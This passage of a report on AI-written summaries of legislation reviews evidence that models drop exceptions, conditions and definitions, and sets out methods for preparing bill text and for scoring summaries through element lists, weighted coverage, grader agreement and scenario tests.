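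The Library also says it would produce datasets for outside groups to train and evaluate models. The 3,000 summaries that CRS has already graded would be a good start. Publishing them with the bills, the model names and the reasons for each rejection would let other researchers count the dropped exceptions and definitions and run newer models on the same bills.

### Tests on French and Spanish texts

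The French government reported a much more favourable result in early 2024 with LLaMandement, a version of Meta's Llama model that it had trained to write neutral summaries of parliamentary amendments for officials preparing for debates. Its developers said the system was as robust as a specialised legal drafter.

The contrast with CRS does not show that the French system was better at reading law, because an amendment is often much shorter than a bill and its proposer may attach an explanation of its purpose. LLaMandement was also trained on examples of the kind of summary its users wanted. The French result is old, but it suggests that a narrow task and suitable training examples can make AI summaries more useful to an institution.

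BOE-XSUM, a 2025 dataset of 3,648 short, plain-language summaries of documents from Spain's official gazette, provides a more direct test of such training. The best model trained on the dataset, a version of GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, reached 41.6 percent accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, the best general model tested without that training, reached 33.5 percent, although it is far larger and newer. This supports the Library's idea of training on legislative data, but even the best model's accuracy was below 50 percent.

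BOE-XSUM is less informative about exceptions because its summaries are extremely short. A sentence such as "the government opens applications for housing grants" may be a good summary for someone scanning the gazette, but it has no room for the income limit, the excluded properties and the deadline. A model could therefore do well on this task while omitting most of what an applicant needs to know.

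### Why answering questions about a statute is easier to score

Some of the closest evidence about exceptions comes from research on statutes already in force. LaborBench is a set of questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Its answer key comes from tables that lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile each year, so a grader can check a tool's answer against the key instead of judging a whole summary.

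A follow-up study tested STARA, a research system built to find and interpret statutory provisions, and two commercial products. STARA answered 83 percent of the questions correctly, Lexis+ AI 64 percent and Westlaw AI 58 percent. STARA sometimes misread exceptions or failed to find the relevant provision. The researchers also found that some of its apparent errors were omissions from the answer key, a set of Labor Department tables that specialist lawyers update every year.

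These percentages don't estimate how many bill summaries would be correct, because a question tells the model what to look for. If someone asks whether the rental bill exempts people who let for only a few nights, a model can search for the exemption and report it. When asked to summarise the bill, it has to select the exemption without that cue. It could therefore answer the question correctly and still leave the exemption out of a 100-word summary. Similarly, in Dewri's privacy example, the exceptions appeared only after a broader prompt.

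The LaborBench task is harder in other ways, because the tools had to find provisions scattered through state law, whereas someone summarising a bill usually has its text. A system that did worse on LaborBench because its search failed might therefore still read a single bill well. Amending bills fall in between, because the summariser has the bill but may still need to find the statute it amends.

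The tests also score different units. A system that answers nine out of ten questions about a bill correctly scores 90 percent. If one summary contained those ten answers and the wrong one concerned who must pay a fine, a strict grader would reject the whole summary. Because CRS's 3 percent and STARA's 83 percent are shares of different things, the gap between them does not measure how much harder summarising is.

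The table lists what each test used and measured. None of the headline results is a count of missing exceptions, scope conditions or definitions.

| Test | Text | Models or tools | Basis for judging | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRS | About 1,000 bills in Congress | Six unnamed models, before May 2026 | Four CRS standards | Under 3 percent of summaries acceptable |
| LLaMandement | French parliamentary amendments | Adapted Llama model, early 2024 | Comparison with specialised drafters | Developers described it as comparable |
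| BOE-XSUM | Documents from Spain's official gazette | Models available by 2025 | Short plain-language summaries | 41.6 percent accuracy for the best model |
| LaborBench follow-up | State unemployment insurance law | STARA, Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI | Labor Department tables | 83, 64 and 58 percent of answers correct |

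## Writing a summary that keeps exceptions, conditions and definitions

A summary can lose an exception before the model writes anything. Someone may upload an old version of the bill, the exception may be in a statute that the bill amends, or software may split the text between a rule and its exception. A better instruction to the model fixes none of these problems, so much of the work is in preparing the text:

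1. Fix the version of the bill.
2. Combine an amending bill with the law it amends.
3. Add the definitions and cross-references that each rule depends on.
4. Split a long bill without separating rules from their exceptions.
5. List the legal elements.
6. Write from the list, with a section number on each statement.
7. State what the summary leaves out.

Section 11 of the New Zealand Parliament's *Legislation Amendment Act 2026* (2026) is a useful example because it has two exceptions and a condition in a few lines. It changes the list of legislation that the Parliamentary Counsel Office is responsible for drafting.

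### Fix the version

New Zealand usually republishes a bill as it passes through Parliament to show the changes, and the reference number identifies the version, according to the Parliamentary Counsel Office's *about bills*. For example, "Bill 275—1" is the first published version of bill 275.

Section 11 shows what can go wrong without that number. In one version of the New Zealand Parliament's *Legislation Amendment Bill*, clause 11(2) stops the office's head from issuing certain notices without an agency's agreement. In the final Act, that condition is in section 11(4), and section 11(2) adds an exception to a different rule. A reader who looked up "11(2)" in the wrong version would find a different qualification from the one the summary described. The exception in section 11(2) of the Act is numbered (1AB) in the bill, which suggests it was added late. If so, a summary of the bill as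 introduced could not have included it.

The writer should save the text being summarized, put its version and date at the top of the summary, and compare the saved text with each new version. The UK Parliament's (2025) explanatory notes on amendments to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, for example, name the print of the bill they refer to. All US House staff can compare versions with Bill to Bill Differences, part of the Comparative Print Suite of web applications (Office of the Clerk, 2026). If only the numbering has changed, the writer can correct the references, but if the new version adds an "unless" clause, the writer should revise what the summary says.

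### Combine an amending bill with the law it amends

Section 11(1) inserts "an Act otherwise provides or" after the word "unless" in an existing provision. Someone with only the bill can tell that this widens an exception, but not which rule the exception applies to.

Plural (2023), a company that makes software for tracking legislation, ran an early test of AI bill summaries. Its policy experts found some of the summaries successful, but in others the model had confused existing law with the bill's proposals. Giving the model only the changes was not a solution, because it then lacked context. Plural gives the example of a minimum wage increase from $12 to $15, which may change only one character of the text.

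Formatting probably adds to the confusion. Many US states print the amended section in full, with deleted words struck through and new words underlined. If software extracts the text without this formatting, deleted and new words look the same, and an exception that the bill repeals can appear in the summary as part of the proposal.

Plural later found a combination of models and prompts that identified most of the changes, though it published no error rates. The test is now mainly of historical interest because much better models have replaced those of 2023, but even a better model needs the current statute to identify the changes.

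The Comparative Print Suite includes a tool, How a Bill Changes Current Law, that produces the necessary comparison. The tool is part of an advanced edition that requires an online course. The Office of the Clerk reported that by July 2026 more than 400 House staff had access to it, as did more than 70 Senate staff in a pilot. The House has about 3,000 Copilot licences in use, so many more of its staff can ask a chatbot to summarise an amending bill than can generate the comparison. The suite itself relies partly on natural language processing, software that interprets ordinary text, so its users should check a few amendments against the bill by hand.

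The model should receive the current and amended versions of the section, each labelled, and an instruction to describe the difference. This also guards against the fault in Florida's lobbying summary, which did not mention the stricter existing ban.

### Add definitions and cross-references

Section 11(3) makes the Parliamentary Counsel Office (PCO) responsible for drafting "any secondary legislation specified in a PCO notice". Secondary legislation means rules that ministers or agencies make under powers an Act gives them. Read alone, the provision seems to let the PCO take over an agency's drafting by issuing a notice.

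The limit is in a separate subsection. The Chief Parliamentary Counsel, who heads the office, "must not make a PCO notice unless satisfied" that the agency responsible for the legislation has agreed. That subsection refers to the drafting provision, but the drafting provision doesn't refer back to it, so a program that only follows references outward from the drafting provision would miss the condition. The program also has to search for provisions that refer to the rule.

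Definitions need a different search, because a defined word usually looks like any other word. A program can collect the defined terms from the bill and the amended Act, find where each one occurs, and attach the definition to the rule that uses it. It should then repeat the search on the definitions, since they often contain other defined terms. It also has to record where each definition applies, because many statutes define a word only "for the purposes of this section", and attaching that meaning to another section would introduce an error.

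In a large statute, defining every term could add more text than the rule itself contains. The writer can start with the terms that decide who is covered, what they must do and what happens if they don't.

### Split a long bill without separating rules from exceptions

Language models can summarise a text poorly even when it fits within their input limit. Current models accept much longer inputs than those available in 2023, when Plural thought that large bills covering many subjects might be too long. New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office found that dividing the text helped when it tested AI on explanatory notes, the clause-by-clause summaries attached to a bill.

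The test was one of five that the office ran with five companies in a six-month research programme. Andy Neale, the office's deputy chief executive for digital services, described the programme at a March 2026 event recorded in the Ministry for Regulation's *AI in action*. The office has about 100 staff and no software developers. It offered each company a fixed NZ$25,000 and, instead of a long specification, one sentence describing what a user needed. The agreements allowed the office to publish the research reports and code. Neale said the companies put in more effort than the office had paid for.

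For the explanatory notes, the office worked with the technology company Catalyst and limited the trial to bills that amend an existing Act. Apolitical, an online network for public servants, describes how the prototype divided the work:

- Ordinary software parsed the documents, using the structured format in which New Zealand already stores its legislation.
- The prototype read the bill against the Act it would amend, and a language model wrote a summary of each change.
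- A drafter reviewed the result and could edit it, request another version or export it for further work.

Ordinary code is well suited to parsing because the structured format already marks where each clause begins and ends. A tested program will find those boundaries the same way every time, while a model might get them wrong.

Catalyst's engineers first gave the model whole bills, and the output needed a lot of human review. Clearer instructions helped with simple amendments but much less with large, complex bills. Processing each clause separately was the "breakthrough", according to Catalyst's *NZ Parliamentary Counsel Office explores legislative drafting with AI*. The company says this let them handle any type of legislation, but the trial was limited to amendment bills, so it can't establish that.

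The team also compared models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The larger models generally wrote better drafts, but they cost more to run and their mistakes were harder to catch. Catalyst worried that drafters would trust them too much, so it let users compare several drafts of the same note. It then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 examples of New Zealand legislation and hosted it within the country because unpublished bills are sensitive.

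These results support working in small sections, but they are weak evidence about omissions. Neither Catalyst nor Apolitical reported how many drafts contained an error or left out an exception. Neale's goal is to halve the time a note takes, but Apolitical notes that nobody measured time savings. By March 2026 the office was moving the tool towards production but had not yet decided what standard of draft it needed.

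Explanatory notes also suit this method unusually well because they have an entry for each clause, including any clause that contains an exception. A 200-word summary of the whole bill has to merge those entries, which can lose the exception.

Splitting a bill into small parts can separate a rule from its exceptions or conditions. A program that split the New Zealand amendment by subsection would put the drafting provision in one part and its condition in the next. A common precaution is to overlap the parts by a few sentences, but this helps only when the exception is close to the split. It is safer to split the text at section boundaries and give the model the definitions and linked provisions from the previous step along with each part. If the model can take the whole bill at once, the writer can supply it for reference and still ask about one section at a time.

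### List the elements before writing

When a model summarizes a bill directly, it selects and phrases the content in one step, leaving no record of what it left out. Listing the bill's legal elements first makes the selection visible. Each entry should give the element's type, section number and exact words, and the rule it limits. The writer then grades the elements by importance, as in the table for the invented rental bill.

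Recording what each element limits keeps the two together. In the New Zealand example, the list records the agency's agreement as a condition of the notice, so a writer who includes the notice in the summary has to include the condition too.

A model can draft the list, but it can also miss things. Ordinary software can help catch omissions at little cost by searching the bill for words that often introduce a qualification, such as "unless", "except", "subject to", "only if" and "means". Someone then confirms that each match has an entry in the list. Three of the four amendments in section 11 contain "unless", so the search would flag them. It would miss qualifications without a signal word, such as a dollar cap in a separate subsection, though a second model may find some of those.

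The list also helps when the summary has to combine several parts of a long bill. It is better to merge the lists from each part and write one summary from them than to summarise each part and then summarise the summaries, because each round of shortening can lose an exception.

### The pull towards unqualified statements

A summary may be broader than its source even when the model has the right text. The most detailed evidence comes from summaries of science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways of broadening a finding: omitting its quantities or the specific group it applied to, changing its past tense to present, and turning it into a recommendation.

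One abstract reported that two specified weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. That description omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 65 of the summaries from ChatGPT-4o contained one, as did 89 from Llama 3.3 and 31 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original texts in this respect.

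People were less likely than the models to broaden the conclusions of full articles. Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference in this respect between the articles and their summaries in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where specialists describe new research for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones. That comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but no Claude model, so it provides little evidence of how the best performers compared with people. Other human writers, such as press officers, might also have broadened the claims more than these specialists did.

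Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies made the summaries worse overall, nearly doubling the odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count on the medical abstracts rose from 46 to 87, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test that explanation.

They also suggest that training contributes, because the people who rate answers may favour confident, widely applicable ones. *Generics in science communication* found that models gave unqualified scientific generalisations higher ratings than either laypeople or experts did. This supports another possibility, that a model which treats such statements as more credible might also write more of them.

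All ten models are now out of date, and the evidence on newer ones is mixed. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tested several leading AI agents that write reports from sources. The agents frequently made oversimplified statements that the cited evidence did not support. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often overstated the strength of medical evidence. For example, when asked whether an operation improved arm function in muscular dystrophy, it answered yes while acknowledging that there were no randomised trials.

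By contrast, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* found no significant differences between expert summaries of guidance on knee rehabilitation and summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. But all the summaries condensed the same guidance, and a small comparison can miss a real difference. The first two studies set different tasks from summarising a single text. Together, the three studies suggest that the tendency persists in newer models, but they don't show how strong it is when a current model summarises one document.

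The percentages don't carry over to law. Statutes are already in the present tense and consist largely of general rules, so one of the three changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted hardly matters there. Losing a specific group or limit still matters a great deal. Omitting "in cities with more than 50,000 residents" from a summary of a bill is much the same mistake as omitting "over 26 weeks" from a summary of a drug trial. Legal limits may be easier for models to keep, because statutes often mark them with words like "unless". But a bill can also contain far more limits than an abstract, so a model has more chances to omit one.

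A prompt should ask for particular content instead of accuracy in general, for example, "For each duty, state who is exempt and under what conditions." Dewri's privacy-policy experiment gives this only limited support because it is a single case with an older model, but the instruction takes little effort to add.

Writers who use a model through its programming interface can often also lower its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower at temperature 0 than at 0.7.

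### Write from the list, with a section number on each statement

A rule and its exception belong in the same sentence, or at least in adjacent ones, so that nobody can shorten the summary by deleting the exception alone. Compare two summaries of the New Zealand amendment:

- The office drafts any secondary legislation specified in a notice (section 67(1)(d)(iii)).
- The office drafts secondary legislation specified in a notice, which its head may issue only if satisfied that the responsible agency agrees (section 67(1)(d)(iii) and (2)).

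Both versions give a correct section number. The reference to subsection (2) shows a checker that the second version includes the condition, whereas "section 67" alone would fit either version. References therefore need to be as specific as the element list, so that software can compare them with the list and report which elements have no matching statement. The software can't check whether a statement with the right number conveys the element correctly.

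The second version keeps the Act's word "satisfied". "Only if the agency agrees" would be shorter and plainer, but it describes a different condition. Suppose the head of the office issues a notice after misreading an agency's letter as consent. The notice would break the rule under the plainer wording but may not under the Act's, because the Act's condition depends on whether the head was satisfied that the agency agreed.

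Words like this are worth copying, as are numbers, dates and states of mind such as "knowingly". Most other language can be plainer. A summary can replace "after the commencement of this Act" with the actual date, and a defined term with an everyday phrase that includes its limit, such as "stays of under 30 nights". Copying whole provisions doesn't solve the problem, as the US tax code's general rule on interest showed.

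### Set the length after making the list

A word limit chosen in advance can make omissions unavoidable. If each critical element takes about 15 words, a bill with ten of them needs a summary of at least 150 words, and a bill with forty needs at least 600. A 200-word summary of the second bill would have to omit most of its critical elements. The writer should therefore count the critical elements before setting the limit.

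If the exceptions, conditions and definitions don't fit, the best solution is usually to make the summary longer or have it cover less of the bill. A summary for rental operators, for example, can leave out what the bill requires of city governments. When the length is fixed, it is safer to leave out a whole rule with its exceptions, and say so, than to cut the exceptions from every rule, because readers can then tell that something is missing.

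A program should also count the words in the summary. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short AI summaries of scientific papers, found extreme variation in their length. A summary much shorter than planned has probably left out elements that the writer had made room for.

### State what the summary leaves out

Official summaries often carry a general warning. For example, the UK Parliament's notes on the data bill state that they are not meant to be a comprehensive description and that people should read them with the bill. This warning is honest, but it would fit any summary, so readers can't use it to tell whether an exemption is missing.

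*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) argues that AI tools for scientific literature should report how much information a summary removed and how recoverable the omissions are. For a bill, recoverability matters more. A farmer who reads "This summary covers 12 of 40 elements" learns that much is missing, but needs a note such as "section 9 contains two further exemptions for farms" to know where to look.

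The element list makes such a note easy to produce, because software can pick out the elements that no statement in the summary cites, and the writer can group them by subject. The note should list critical elements first and cover minor ones, such as reporting duties, in a single phrase. For the New Zealand example, the note could read: "This summary describes section 11(3) and (4) of the Legislation Amendment Act 2026, as enacted. It leaves out section 11(1) and (2), under which other Acts can override two of the office's drafting responsibilities."

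## Scoring a summary for what it leaves out

Researchers who compare thousands of summaries need a score that software can calculate. The two most common are support, which measures how much of a summary is backed by the bill, and word overlap, which counts the words a machine-written summary shares with a human-written reference summary. Both can stay high when a summary omits an exception, because neither compares the summary with a list of what the bill contains.

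### Why word overlap and support miss exceptions

The best-known measure of word overlap is ROUGE. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L measures the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. Recall is the result divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the result divided by the length of the machine-written summary. Researchers usually report the F-score, which combines the two.

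Suppose the reference summary of the invented rental bill includes this sentence: "Operators must register before advertising a rental unless they let for 14 nights or fewer a year." A model that writes "if" instead of "unless" puts the duty on exactly the people the bill exempts, but its sentence still shares 16 of 17 words with the reference. A correct paraphrase, "Hosts need to sign up before listing a property, except those with at most two weeks of bookings annually", shares only "before" and "a".

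If the reference is 200 words long, deleting the ten-word exemption lowers recall by 5 percentage points and doesn't lower precision. Harmless rewording elsewhere in the summary could easily lower the scores more.

An ordinary support check misses the deletion too, as with the late-fee bill, because every remaining statement is still in the bill.

### BillSum and its human references

Much of the research on summarising US bills relies on *BillSum* (Kornilova and Eidelman, 2019), a dataset that pairs 22,218 bills in Congress from 1993 to 2018 with their CRS summaries, and 1,237 California bills with summaries by the state's Legislative Counsel. It includes only bills of 5,000 to 20,000 characters, so it excludes the longest bills, which have the most to leave out. Most of the reference summaries are 1,000 to 2,000 characters long, and their length has little to do with the length of the bill.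 The reference summary of a 20,000-character bill is therefore about as long as that of a 5,000-character bill, and has to omit far more.

One of the bills that Kornilova and Eidelman reproduce caps grants to women's business centres at $250,000 a year, but lets the agency exceed the cap under conditions that include raising more than $250,000 from non-federal sources. The human summary, as they print it, gives the cap without the exception. Another bill sets out when a government department must declare a backlog of petitions to list endangered species, with a threshold of 5 percent. Its summary mentions a process for declaring a backlog but doesn't explain what counts as one.

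A score based on these references repeats their omissions. If a model's summary includes the exception to the $250,000 cap, the exception earns no ROUGE credit and the extra words lower the summary's precision. A summary that leaves the exception out matches the reference better. The error is treating these references as complete accounts of the law, when CRS writes them to cover only a bill's major points. The same caution applies to the EUR-Lex-Sum dataset, which pairs EU legal acts with human-written summaries in 24 languages (*A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization*, 2025).

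California's references are better in one respect because they explain the existing law before the change, which Florida's ballot summary on lobbying leaves out. Training or scoring a model on them rewards it at least somewhat for including that information.

Scores from a model judge, a language model that reads and rates summaries, depend less on exact wording. In *Thomson*, a report on language models developed at Thomson Reuters, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) used a model judge to test models on BillSum. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each model's summaries with the human references and rated them on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and hallucination. The test covered 3,269 congressional bills and all 1,237 from California.

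Only one of those five ratings concerns omissions, and the report gives no separate figure for it. Its summarisation score combines the two BillSum tests with two tasks on court documents. The ten larger models in the comparison scored between 82.5 and 90.0, but scores this high don't rule out substantial omissions. If the five ratings count equally, a summary with full marks on four of them and half marks for completeness scores 90.

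Completeness here is also measured against the reference. A judge that sees the reference but not the bill could even mark a summary's mention of the exception to the $250,000 cap as a hallucination. Chen and colleagues also warn that the answers to public benchmarks can end up in the training data of later models. BillSum has been public since 2019, so a high score on it may partly reflect memorization.

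The same report has stronger evidence for using a judge differently, to score precision and recall separately. On answers to legal questions, ROUGE-L had a correlation of only 0.11 with four legal experts' ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A judge that gave each answer a single overall score reached 0.35. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the judge scored precision and recall separately and counted recall only against points marked as required in the reference answer. BillSum's references don't mark required points, so anyone who wants to score bill summaries this way first has to decide which points are required.

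### Taking the answer key from the bill

Human-written summaries can be unreliable references for scoring AI summaries, as research on medical notes shows. AI scribes draft a clinician's notes from a conversation with a patient, and developers commonly score the drafts against notes by human clinicians. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 of these reference notes with transcripts of the same consultations. All 98 had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, missing facts made up 56 percent of all discrepancies, material or not. Others were incorrect statements or tentative diagnoses recorded as definite.

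Not all of these are clinical mistakes, because a concise note can properly leave out much of a conversation. But they make the notes a poor answer key, since a scribe would get no credit for recording a fact the clinician had left out. The rate for bill summaries could be quite different, because legislative analysts have the text in front of them, which should prevent some errors, but they also leave out more on purpose.

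Fox and colleagues therefore built their key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation without seeing any note. Each entry held one fact and a supporting quotation of at most 25 words, and had to preserve any ambiguity in the transcript. Three further model checks looked for unsupported facts, for trivial or missing ones, and for information from outside the transcript. Each list with serious faults got one revision, and the researchers dropped it if the faults remained.

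In a test on 30 consultations for which people had already written lists of facts, three of the lists the method produced failed the checks. The other 27 contained 646 of the 650 facts that the human lists required.

The method suits bills well, since a bill is already a written text with numbered parts. An element list like the one for writing a summary can serve as the key if it follows a few more rules:

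- Each entry holds one element. "Operators who let for 14 nights or fewer are exempt if they let only one dwelling" needs two entries, or graders won't know how to mark a summary that conveys half of it.
- If a provision has two plausible readings, the entry records both. "Knowing violations" in the rental bill is an example.
- The list includes a few wrong statements that a careless summary might make, such as "all operators must register", so that graders watch for them.
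- Nobody changes the list after seeing the summaries.

The last rule matters because how the list divides the law affects the score. If the list has separate entries for the existence of a fine and its amount, a summary that mentions a $500 fine gains an extra point, although the law is the same.

The list also has to be independent of the person or model that wrote the summary. Writers can use their own element lists to plan a summary, but those lists are weak answer keys for scoring it. An exemption the writer overlooked would be missing from both the list and the summary, and the summary would score full marks.

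A list that is too long can also make a good short summary look incomplete. The automatic lists in the medical study tended to have more entries than the human ones, and an early version of the instructions produced lists full of conversational detail that no clinician would expect in a note. Padding a bill's list with findings and reporting duties would create the same problem. Fox and colleagues dealt with this by separating core facts from background and testing only the core facts. Grading every element by importance serves the same purpose but allows more than two levels.

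### Getting graders to agree on importance

Importance is hard to grade consistently. When two models graded the same 171 details of consultations by their own sense of importance, their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

- kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

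A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

The rental bill shows how the calculation works. The first grading of its ten elements, which relied on the materiality test, made seven of them critical, two important and one minor. Suppose a second grader follows this written rubric:

- Critical (weight 3): decides whether someone has a duty or can owe a fine.
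- Important (weight 2): decides how much someone owes or when the duty starts.
- Minor (weight 1): does neither.

Under the rubric, elements 1 to 7 are critical, 8 and 9 are important, and 10 is minor. The second grader therefore disagrees with the first about two elements, rating the rule that only knowing violations lead to a fine (7) higher, as critical, and the amount of $500 a day (8) lower, as important.

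The graders agree on eight elements out of ten. Both called 70 percent of the elements critical, 20 percent important and 10 percent minor, so if they had assigned those grades at random, they would still have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 54 percent. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or 0.57.

A written rubric appears to improve agreement a great deal. With one, two models in the medical study reached a kappa of 0.66 on 683 details. Some of the improvement may have other causes, because more than the rubric changed. The first pair of models were successive versions from one family, the second pair came from different families, and the two pairs graded different sets of details. The rubric also made the models grade more severely. When Fox and colleagues compared one family's grades with and without it, kappa between the two sets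 was only 0.39.

Human checks on the rubric were small but encouraging. Two clinicians split 32 findings between them, and their grades matched the rubric-based grades on 25. The rest differed by no more than one grade.

Where the two models still disagreed, the medical benchmark used the lower grade. That suits a study meant to avoid exaggerating the harm of an omission. Someone deciding whether to publish a bill summary should probably use the higher grade, so that a gap that might be serious lowers the summary's score more.

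### Plain and weighted coverage

Plain coverage counts every element equally. With a graded list, the score can also reflect importance:

- weighted coverage = total weight of the elements conveyed ÷ total weight of the list

Under the second grader's rubric, the rental bill's total weight is 7 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 26. Consider two summaries of it:

- Summary A: "From 1 January 2028, operators must register with their city before advertising a rental. Violations carry a fine of $500 a day."
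- Summary B: the same text, followed by "Operators who let for 14 nights or fewer a year are exempt."

Summary A conveys elements 1, 8 and 9. Its plain coverage is 3 out of 10, and its weighted coverage is (3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 26, or 0.27. Summary B adds element 4, which raises plain coverage to 4 out of 10 and weighted coverage to 10 ÷ 26, or 0.38. With the first grader's weights, the weighted scores would be 0.31 and 0.42, so the graders' disagreement doesn't change which summary scores higher.

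A single total doesn't show which kinds of element are missing. Elements 2 to 7 are the bill's definitions, exceptions and scope conditions. A conveys none of them and B conveys one. Reporting this count separately takes no extra work once the list exists, and it lets readers see that A describes the duty but includes almost nothing about who falls outside it.

A summary can also convey an element only in part, as "short-term rentals" does for the definition in element 2. Chen and colleagues account for this when they score legal research reports. They give 1 point for an item that the report addresses, half a point if it does so partially and none if it doesn't. They also divide the items into required and helpful ones, and a helpful item counts only if the report includes it. If element 10, the yearly report on registrations, were helpful rather than required, Summary A, which omits it,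 would score 3 out of 9. Including it would raise the score to 4 out of 10, but omitting it would not lower the score. This suits a summary for operators, who don't need element 10.

Their formula scores a contradicted item as zero, the same as a missing one. For bills, graders should count contradictions separately, because a summary that wrongly puts the exemption at 40 nights could mislead someone more seriously than one that never mentions an exemption.

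### The scenario test

Coverage measures each element separately, but the answer to a real question usually depends on several elements at once. A scenario test therefore checks whether a reader of the summary and a reader of the full text reach the same answer about a concrete case.

To run this kind of test, one person writes cases based on the bill and answers each, citing the sections that decide it. A second person, who hasn't read the bill, then answers the same cases from the summary alone. The score is the share of answers that match. If the second person can't tell, the scorer should record that separately from a wrong answer, because a reader who notices a gap may look up the bill.

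The six cases below test both summaries. Unless otherwise stated, the operator knows about the law, is in a large city after the start date, and lets one flat for short stays totalling 100 nights a year.

| Case | Full bill | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The standard case | Must register | Must register | Must register |
| One flat, 10 nights a year | Exempt | Must register | Exempt |
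| Two flats, 10 nights a year in all | Must register | Must register | Exempt |
| A room in the operator's own home | Need not register | Must register | Must register |
| A flat in a small town | Need not register | Must register | Must register |
| An operator unaware of the duty: is there a fine? | No fine | $500 a day | $500 a day |
| Answers that match the full bill | – | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The last case assumes that a "knowing" violation requires knowledge of the duty. If it requires only that operators know what they are doing, the bill imposes a fine, and both summaries match in three of the six cases.

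On either reading, B does better than A on coverage but no better on the scenarios. Adding the exemption without its limit makes the answer to the second case right and the answer to the third wrong. Adding a true element to a summary can only raise coverage, but it can lower scenario agreement. Adding the yearly report to A would raise its plain coverage to B's level without changing any of the six answers.

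Adding three words improves Summary B: "Operators who let only one dwelling, for 14 nights or fewer a year, are exempt." This version has a weighted coverage of 13 ÷ 26, or 0.50, and matches the bill in three cases. Its remaining errors all make the law look stricter than it is.

That difference in direction suggests adding a rule that some errors fail a summary outright. Chen and colleagues describe two outside benchmarks with such rules. One, for legal research, gives an answer credit only if it meets every requirement, because a partly correct legal answer can seem sound while leaving out a critical point. The other, for financial analysis, gives a zero to any answer that gets a "dealbreaker" fact wrong. Requiring every element would fail nearly all short summaries. Making it a dealbreaker to state an exception without its limits would fail B, while A and the repaired version would still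 be compared by score.

Scenario scores depend heavily on who chooses the cases. The table weights all six equally, but real operators won't be evenly spread across them. Suppose that out of 1,000 operators, 850 fit the standard case, 100 fit the second, 10 fit the third and the rest fit the others. Summary A would then give the right answer to 860 operators and Summary B to 950, but B would leave ten exposed to a daily fine. An institution that knows roughly who reads its summaries should report both the share of readers who get the right answer and the number of cases in which a wrong answer could lead to a penalty.

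Without such knowledge, a reasonable set has a standard case, one case for each critical element, and a pair of cases straddling each numerical limit, such as 14 and 15 nights. The same set must apply to every summary in the comparison. Otherwise a writer could look better just by getting easier cases.

### Checklists, arguments and legal meaning

Researchers have tested versions of some of these ideas on other legal texts. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) scores summaries of US civil rights lawsuits with a checklist of 26 items, such as the filing date, the parties and the remedies sought. For each item, a model extracts the answer from the machine-written summary and from an expert's summary, then compares them. The machine-written summary gets 1 point if the answers match, half a point if one contains the other, and none if they differ. Items with several answers, such as a list of parties,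 get credit for each match.

Twelve models summarised 100 cases. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had 66.6 percent precision and 55.3 percent recall, even though its prompt included definitions of the checklist items. Ten of the twelve had precision at least ten points higher than recall, so they left out information more often than they added information that the expert summary lacked. The models did especially badly on rare items such as settlements.

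Newer models have replaced all twelve, so the percentages are out of date, but one comparison still supports listing a bill's elements before summarising it. When models went through the documents piece by piece and filled in the checklist, recall was on average 28 points higher than in the top models' summaries. This suggests that the models could find much of the missing information but lost it while condensing.

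A fixed checklist is easy to reuse but can't cover everything. Dou and colleagues found that 78 percent of the expert summaries contained facts outside the checklist, with an average of 6.8 such facts, and they added a separate score for these. A checklist for bills could include who must act, who is exempt, what the penalty is and when the law takes effect. It would still need extra entries for provisions specific to one bill.

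Giving half marks for partial answers is also risky for legal texts. Under the lawsuit rules, "people who let for 14 nights or fewer" would earn half a point as a description of the rental bill's exemption, even though that answer misleads the owner of two flats.

The lawsuit scores also depend on expert summaries, which can have omissions too. To avoid this, Dou and colleagues built an agent, a model that can search and read documents in several steps, to fill in the checklist directly from the case files. This was less accurate than extracting the items from a human summary, but the agent could use information that the summary's writer had left out.

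Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, used a separate key for each document. They worked with Canadian court opinions in which annotators had labelled the issues, reasons and conclusions. GPT-4o split each labelled argument into small facts, and a model judge marked every fact as supported by the summary, missing from it or contradicted by it. The score uses two averages:

- coverage of an argument = facts that the summary conveys correctly ÷ facts in the argument
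- coverage of the document = average coverage of its arguments

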